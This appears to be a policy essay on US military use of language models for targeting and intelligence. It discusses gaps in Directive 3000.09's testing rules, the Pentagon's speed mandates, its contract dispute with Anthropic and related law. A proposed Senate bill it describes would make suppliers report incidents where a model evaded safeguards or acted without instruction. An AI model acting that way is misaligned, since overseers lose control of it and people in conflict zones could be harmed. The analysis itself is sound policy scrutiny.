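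Other uses are much closer to an attack. US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank targets in Iran. The strategy's Agent Network project ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In June the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would give commanders information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

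Developers could also put generative models inside weapons. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes how a model might turn a spoken order into a plan, or recognise from people's behaviour that they are no longer fighting. But it might misunderstand the order and send the weapon across a border, or fail to recognise a surrender in a language it handles badly. Boulanin adds that no robust methods exist for estimating how likely such a model is to produce an untrustworthy output.

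### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so it applies equally to weapons run by language models, narrow learned models and written rules.

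A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain type. The weapon's software may find possible targets, identify them and rank them by priority. If a model labels a building a command post and an officer selects it, the weapon can count as semi-autonomous, even if the officer knows nothing about the building except the model's output.

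Developers must design both kinds of weapon so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. This does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive does not define the phrase, as the Arms Control Association noted when the directive appeared. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

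The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. This is a fair point, since a crew defending a ship from missiles has less time to deliberate than an officer planning to bomb a house. But a rule could still set a minimum for each kind of attack.

The directive requires training and clear displays but sets no minimum time for a decision, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken its rule on human judgement. Suppose an officer's screen shows the model's label for a building, the photographs the label is based on and a button to reject the target. This design allows the officer to exercise judgement. If commanders then give the officer 20 seconds per building, the officer has almost no time to look at the photographs, even though the design is the same.

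### Tests without a pass mark

The directive's testing duties address several weaknesses of learned models. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts to it, look for unexpected behaviour, and show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for further input. After the weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests, and check that updates have not weakened critical safety features.

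However, the directive does not set a permitted failure rate. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon minimises failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. An under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures for them.

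The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every non-AI part of a weapon. For the AI, the directive calls for testable requirements based on the department's ethical principles. One of those principles, reliability, requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses. This rule fits a classifier that picks out launchers better than a chatbot that answers any question an officer types.

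A single failure rate for all weapons would make little sense, because misidentifications are more tolerable in a torpedo waiting in deep water than in a missile searching a city. Industrial equipment poses the same problem, and IEC 61508 handles it by setting four bands of reliability. The directive has no equivalent, so a developer cannot tell from it whether a model that mislabels one building in 100 is good enough.

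### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials check the test plans and later the results, and confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

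Many systems do not need this review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal weapons, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as missiles and drones. The table applies these rules to four invented cases.

| What the model does | How the directive treats the system | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises intercepted messages and calls a building a command post | Not a weapon system | No |
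| Ranks buildings in a missile's software, and an operator selects one | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Picks which incoming missiles to shoot down at a base, under supervision | Autonomous weapon, exempt as local defence | No |
| Searches a district and attacks any building it identifies as a command post | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

Drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, the emergencies that Emil Michael raised with Anthropic, would probably fall under the exemption for local defence, so US rules already allow a quick automatic response to them. The exemption waives only the senior review, so developers still have to test the weapon.

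In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for any weapon. The testing duties still apply, because they are in a different part of the directive.

A weapon that has passed review needs another if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what the officials approved. Replacing the language model in an autonomous weapon might be such a change. The directive does not explain how to judge whether a new model is substantially different, and a short list of changes in a supplier's release notes would be a poor guide.

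### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

For language models, the most important gap in the directive is that it does not cover decision-support software. Armed American teams prepared to board a Chinese ship because the chatbot had wrongly reported nuclear components on it. Since the chatbot was not a weapon, the directive did not require anyone to test it against an adversary or have senior officials review it.

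The Pentagon has a stricter rule for computer code. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats code written by AI as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through much the same review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and the team must record the models and versions it used.

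A similar rule for intelligence would treat a chatbot's claim about a building as unverified until someone compared it with the original messages or photographs. The record of models and versions would stay with the report, so an officer reading it weeks later could see that the claim came from a chatbot. Checking a claim can be harder than checking code, because a programmer can run the code but an analyst may have no way to see inside the building.

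### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon appears to have left Directive 3000.09 unchanged in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) was still calling for the directive's definitions to be updated (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). But new policies issued alongside the directive emphasize speed more.

The January strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes that speed a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could in principle waive the testing it requires. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before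 full production, so those tests are harder to remove.

Thirty days is enough for a narrow test. To support a limit of one false answer in 1,000, testers would have to check 100 answers a day and find no errors. For the same assurance in each of 50 situations, they would have to check 5,000 a day. They would also need to know the right answers, and in intelligence work, finding these can take longer than 30 days for a single case.

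The strategy directs officials to measure how fast they deploy models, how much people use them and how the models affect missions. It does not require officials to count false outputs. A commander could therefore meet the targets for speed and use with a model that often misidentified buildings, unless the errors showed up in the measure of mission effects.

In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack. The text is unpublished, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes it. According to the doctrine, people now initiate actions, while in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

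A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, which the department could change under Directive 3000.09 without amending the directive.

A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning work to keep AI reliable and under control, one of its four pillars. It also repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not assign the assurance work to any office or direct money to it.

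### How closely projects follow the rules

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how 10 military AI projects were applying the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. The tenets, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said people were expected to follow the memo but that it was not a formal department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

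The GAO asked one official about each project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically or process surveillance data. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

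The answers cannot show how common these problems are, because the GAO chose 10 projects from more than 300, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a targeting system has no assurance that anyone will notice its errors once it is in use.

The office responsible for guidance on the tenets was also understaffed, with only three of its 10 authorised posts filled in February 2026. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the department had difficulties that the council might have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible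 AI Council, Staffing*.

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, so it relies on some of this unfinished work. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

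### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that limit lawful military work. These requirements conflicted with Anthropic's refusal to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The disagreement escalated in early 2026, around the time Central Command was using Claude in the Iran campaign.

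In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on 8 October that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was unresolved and relations were badly damaged.

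Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question from whether a model is reliable enough to help with it. A contract for "any lawful use" settles neither question, and it prevents the supplier from refusing a use for which it considers its model too unreliable. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, but under such a contract it has to find the model's limits itself, and its office for responsible AI had seven vacancies in February.

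### A rule that asks for truthfulness by name

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

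This definition is better than the order's title suggests. It covers correct answers and some of the caution that calibration measures. A model that answered an officer with "the messages conflict, and this building may be a block of flats" would meet it. But the order sets no maximum error rate, includes no test of whether an answer reflects the model's own information, and does not require that people be able to check an answer before they act on it.

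Suppliers show compliance mostly through documents. Under December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, agencies ask a supplier for its acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and instructions for users. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, a supplier that fails to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

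These penalties would work well against a pattern of slanted answers that users can recognise. They would be less effective against a false claim that a relief valve is closed or that a building is a command post, because the reader usually has no reason to report it. The order also directs the budget office to account for technical limits and to make exceptions for national-security systems where appropriate, so the truthfulness requirement is weakest for systems where a false answer could lead to an attack.

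The Pentagon's January strategy revives part of the idea. It rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it gave the AI office 90 days to make benchmarks of objectivity a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy does not define objectivity. A benchmark of questions about disputed politics could show whether a model was slanted, but it would not measure how often the model mistook a school for a barracks.

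### International law

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a house or school is being used for military action, they must presume that it is not. These duties apply to people, so an officer cannot meet them just by repeating a model's answer. The protocol does not specify how much checking is feasible when an officer has hundreds of recommendations to review.

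Article 36 of the protocol requires each member state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do not have to apply a reliability standard, but errors still matter because the protocol forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. A model that often mistakes homes for command posts might fail the review for this reason.

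Governments rarely publish these reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs one. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy, repeated in Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons when the Defense Department buys or modifies them.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A model that protects a power station from overheating could fall under the accuracy rule, but one used only to select military targets would be exempt.

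Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. Drafts from 2025 focused on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An agreement based on those drafts would leave out most decision-support systems, as Directive 3000.09 does.

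### Whether speed and testing conflict

Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in January that it was unacceptable for military staff and committee work to take months or years. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that removing many barriers was overdue. New models can also be more truthful than the ones they replace. The best scores on the AA-Omniscience test rose sharply in less than a year, so officers who had to wait that long for a new model would have been using a much less reliable one.

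That is a good argument for moving quickly with research, drafting and other work that people can check. It is weaker for targeting, where a model's average score can rise while it gets worse at something important, such as abstaining when it lacks information. A new model may also fail in ways that officers who are used to the old one do not expect.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing could even slow adoption, because officers will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified how it fails. They note that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Their evidence on hallucination is less convincing, because the figures come from a benchmark published in April 2025 and models have improved since. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University rejects the idea that AI must be either responsible or useful. He told Military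 Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations, and that testing helps operators learn a system's limits.

Directive 3000.09 already requires much of this testing. In 2023 a Pentagon official described the new version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a department website, and said leaders still considered the 2012 original fundamentally sound. That view is reasonable for the weapons of 2012, when a machine that recommended targets could not also write a persuasive report about them. The Pentagon could extend the testing requirements to decision-support systems without banning those systems or requiring three senior officials to approve each one.

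A public list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers would help to show whether the push for speed has weakened testing. For each waived test, auditors could compare the errors made in service by models that skipped it with those made by models that took it in full. If the two groups made equally few errors, the test was probably an unnecessary delay. The comparison would require the department to monitor models in service, and three of the officials in the GAO's review could not confirm that it does.

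### A Senate bill and a new command

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their models and any incidents in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instruction. They would have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

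The bill, which was still a proposal in October 2026, deals mainly with security. Its reporting duties could reveal a serious fault in a targeting model if the supplier knew about it. But Vincent's account mentions no duty to measure how often a model gives false answers, and a supplier may never see the classified cases in which its model was wrong.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon aimed to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command begin work by 1 October. Congress would have to authorise the command, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation passed.

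The planners want the command to have some powers to buy equipment, as the armed services do. Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons. The new command is not among them, so if it bought its own autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to amend the directive or assign the testing to someone else.
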